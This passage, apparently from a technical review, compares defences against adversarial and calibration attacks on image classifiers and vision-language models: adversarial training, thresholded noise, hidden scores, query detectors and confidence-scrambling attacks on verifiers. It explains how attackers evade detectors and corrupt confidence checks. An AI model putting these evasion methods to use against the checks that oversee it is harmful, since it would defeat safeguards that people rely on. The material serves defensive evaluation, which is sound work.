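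Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate for ordinary users. The adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models tested by Ngnawé and colleagues had accuracies of 54 to 74 per cent, compared with 72 to 83 per cent for the ordinary models used by Raina and Gales. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, and the effect on accuracy wasn't reported for the experiment with selected images.

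Adversarial training leaves fewer inputs that an attacker can flip, but it often makes the logit margin a better guide to which inputs those are. An attacker with a large pool may therefore benefit more from sorting by margin than before, even though each random attempt is less likely to succeed. Rankings made before the training are out of date, so testers need to score the inputs again.

### Applying a defence only below a threshold

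Some defences alter every input before classifying it, for example by adding random noise, cropping and resizing the image, or compressing it as a JPEG. These defences disrupt attacks but also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Zimmer and colleagues proposed applying them only when the model's confidence is below a threshold, τ. The model is more confident than this on most ordinary images, so they pass through unchanged.

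The method relies on label-only attacks searching repeatedly for the decision boundary, where confidence is at most 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would be too low, because it would never trigger the defence with two classes and would cover only part of the region around the boundary with more. In the two-class linear model whose weights have an L2 norm of 5, a threshold of 0.8 covers inputs within 0.28 of the boundary, and a threshold of 0.97 covers those within 0.70.

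The table gives results for random noise on CIFAR-10 against PopSkipJump, a label-only attack designed for models with random outputs. The attack could use 20,000 queries per image and an L2 perturbation of up to 3.

| Threshold τ | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 71% |
| 1 (always on) | 82% | 71% |

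Setting the threshold at 0.8 instead of adding noise to every image recovers 12 points of accuracy but loses 12 points of robust accuracy. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how often the operator expects attacks. The operator can easily change the threshold later, because the method requires no retraining.

On ImageNet, JPEG compression with a threshold of 0.3 raised robust accuracy against SurFree, another label-only attack, from 61 to 82 per cent, while accuracy fell from 81 to 80 per cent. The ImageNet results for PopSkipJump are uninformative because that attack failed on 97 per cent of images even without a defence.

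These figures are less certain than they look. Zimmer and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 100 images per setting, so a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points. In one series on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy moved between 47 and 94 per cent with no clear pattern as the threshold rose. They also compared the best of up to 77 combinations of threshold and defence strength with the best of six or seven always-on settings. Choosing the best of many noisy results tends to exaggerate the gain, much as choosing the easiest inputs does. The advantage of 8 or 9 points they report for noise on CIFAR-10 could be partly chance, but the 34-point gain against SurFree is too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

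The comparison with adversarial training is mixed. At an accuracy of about 91 per cent on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained model had a robust accuracy of 83 per cent against PopSkipJump, compared with 43 per cent for thresholded cropping. Against SurFree, thresholded JPEG compression had a robust accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the adversarially trained model.

The defence reduces accuracy for ordinary users only when the model is unsure about their inputs. If the model is less confident on a rare class, members of that class bear most of the loss. The lowest-confidence seeds start inside the protected region, so they lose some of their advantage for an attacker. Attacks on high-confidence seeds also have to enter that region to reach the decision boundary. Zimmer and colleagues expect the method to work best against label-only attacks, because attackers who can see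 the scores can more easily avoid low-confidence regions.

### Withholding or rounding scores

If a service returns only labels, attackers cannot sort seeds by its confidence. Many attacks also take longer, as Ilyas and colleagues showed in tests on ImageNet.

A more recent paper, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), studies models that answer questions about images. In one experiment, a separate model acted as a verifier and scored whether each answer was correct. The researchers measured how often it gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one, where 50 per cent is no better than chance. The average over 12 pairs of models was 66 per cent without an attack, 60 per cent when the attacker could see only the verifier's decisions, 48 per cent when the attacker could see the verifier's scores, and 29 per cent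 when the attacker had full access.

Hiding the scores therefore helped, but attackers who saw only decisions could still flip about half of them. The verifier's confidence predicted which decisions the attack could flip. For the pair with the strongest verifier, the average distance between the original score and the decision threshold was 0.335 for decisions the attack couldn't flip and 0.047 for those it did.

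An attacker who can't see the target's confidence can still rank inputs by the average confidence of local models, which worked about as well in the image tests by Raina and Gales. Withholding confidence scores therefore prevents the most direct ranking, but an attacker can still produce a useful one.

Rounding the scores is a weaker defense because it barely changes the order of the least confident inputs. Rounding to one or two decimal places may still slow attacks that depend on small changes in the score.

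Both measures take information away from ordinary users. Without scores, a customer can't send doubtful cases to a person or set a stricter cut-off for high-stakes decisions. Rounded scores still allow this, unless the cut-off, such as 0.997, needs more precision than the service returns.

### Detecting related queries

Query-based attacks send many slightly different versions of the same image. Detectors that store past queries can look for similar ones and reject them or return an uninformative answer. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues examined three recent detectors whose developers had claimed that a leading adaptive attack never succeeded against them. Attacks tailored to the detectors' weaknesses succeeded on between 39 and more than 99 per cent of images at an L-infinity limit of 0.05. At a limit of 0.09, adding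 random cropping to one detector reduced the highest success rate against it from 75.5 to 49 per cent. Detection can therefore make attacks harder, but a defender shouldn't treat it as complete protection.

False alarms are the main problem for ordinary users, especially when different classes look alike. Ali and colleagues tested a detector called AdvQDet on German traffic signs and counted how often it mistook an image for a variation of one from a different class.

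| Sign | False alarms, similarity threshold 0.90 | False alarms, similarity threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 91% | 32% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 73% |
| Stop | 16% | 0.5% |

When AdvQDet raises an alarm, it returns the stored prediction for the most similar earlier query. A false alarm could therefore give an ordinary user the label of a different speed-limit sign. Raising the similarity threshold reduces this risk but lets more related queries pass as unrelated.

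These detectors also need space to store past queries. The AdvQDet paper estimates that keeping 100 queries for each of a million users would take about 95 gigabytes. Another detector clears its history every 24 hours to limit its size, but this also erases evidence of attacks in progress. Storing queries may also raise privacy concerns, even if the service keeps only a numerical summary of each image.

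Detection makes sorting more useful to an attacker, because it hinders long attacks more than short ones. AdvQDet typically raises its first alarm by the third related query. In the CIFAR-10 batch attack by Suya and colleagues, the ten easiest seeds took an average of 3.4 queries each. An attack on one of those seeds might therefore finish at about the time of the first alarm, while an attack on a hard seed would continue long afterwards. Detectors like AdvQDet were not designed to stop transfer attacks, which may need only one query per image. A defender should therefore measure how many inputs an attacker can flip within the first few queries, since detection protects those inputs least.

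### Attacks on confidence itself

Review queues and threshold-triggered defences assume that confidence reflects how the model responds to an ordinary input. An attacker can change the confidence without changing the label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, describe four versions:

- An underconfidence attack reduces the gap between the predicted class's probability and the next highest.
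- An overconfidence attack pushes the predicted class's probability towards 1.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones.
- A random confidence attack moves each input towards a randomly chosen confidence, which makes the scores look less suspicious but leaves them with little meaning.

In the two-class linear model, with weights of L2 norm 5 and a perturbation limit of 0.1, an attacker can move the logit margin by up to 0.5. An input with a margin of 2.0 has a confidence of 0.88, which the attacker can move anywhere from 0.82 to 0.92. If the defender reviews every input with confidence below 0.85, this input can end up on either side of the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 0.91 would catch every input whose confidence was below 0.85 before the attack, but would also send more ordinary inputs to review.

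Confidence can shift much more in a deep network. An underconfidence attack is essentially an ordinary attack that stops just before the decision boundary, so an attacker who can change an input's predicted class within the perturbation limit can also make the scores of its top two classes nearly equal. PGD can change the prediction for nearly every image on undefended models, so an attacker with full access to such a model could push nearly every image into the low-confidence group.

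Obadinma and colleagues also calculate the most damage that a maximum miscalibration attack could do. They measure it by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model with K classes has accuracy q. In the worst case, its correct predictions have a confidence of 1/K, which leaves a gap of 1 − 1/K, and its wrong predictions have a confidence of 1, which leaves a gap of 1. The average is

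q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K.

At 90 per cent accuracy, this limit is 0.55 for two classes and 0.991 for 100. It is smaller for two classes because a two-class model's confidence can't fall below 0.5.

In the tests, attacks greatly distorted confidence in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, whether or not the attacker had access to the model's internals. The researchers found significant limitations in the existing defences and in two of their own. One of these raises low confidence scores by a fixed rule. That may improve average calibration, but a rule that keeps scores in the same order can't restore a ranking that the attack has scrambled.

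According to Obadinma and colleagues, Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that an attacker could undermine systems that rely on uncertainty without causing any new errors, by moving correctly classified inputs closer to the decision boundary and misclassified ones further away. Khanmohammadi and colleagues add that this attack defeated several ways of estimating uncertainty, including averaging the outputs of several models.

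In August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues extended the idea to complete written answers. They altered each image by at most 8/255 and required the text of the model's answer to stay exactly the same. They tested four vision-language models on three sets of questions, using seven confidence scores based on the model's outputs or internal features. Before the attack, the typical score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 72 to 83 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it did so 9 per cent of the time or less for every combination of model and question set.

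That attacker knew which answers were correct. A more realistic one would have to guess which were correct from the model's original confidence, lowering high scores and raising low ones. Even so, when the researchers tested this on two scores, correct answers ranked above wrong ones only 26 to 46 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

Such an attack can make a confidence check harmful. Suppose a model gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and a check accepts 60 of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones. Accepted answers are then 97 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent without the check. If an attack changes the accepted answers to 20 correct and 17 wrong, their accuracy falls to 54 per cent. In the study, a check accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers before the attack. After it, the check accepted up to 84.8 per cent of the wrong answers it had previously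 rejected. When the attack targeted the check directly, accepted answers were less accurate than the full set in all 12 combinations.

Training the score to be more resistant did not solve the problem. On one model, the lightest training produced a score that ranked answers correctly 87 per cent of the time without an attack and 6 per cent with one. Stronger training raised accuracy under attack to 39 per cent but reduced accuracy without an attack to 63 per cent. An independent verifier resisted attacks better, but only while the attacker had no access to it.

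The attack has practical limits. It requires full access to the answering model and control of the image, and a perturbation made for one model does not transfer to others. Recompressing images as JPEGs at quality 50 cut the range over which the attacker could move the scores by a quarter to two-thirds. On long answers, some scores stayed above chance on two of the four models.

A defender who sorts inputs by confidence should also review a random sample of the high-confidence group, because an attacker can't avoid random selection by raising the score. If an overconfidence attack moved 200 wrong predictions from the review queue into the high-confidence group, a random check of 5 per cent of that group would find about ten of them.
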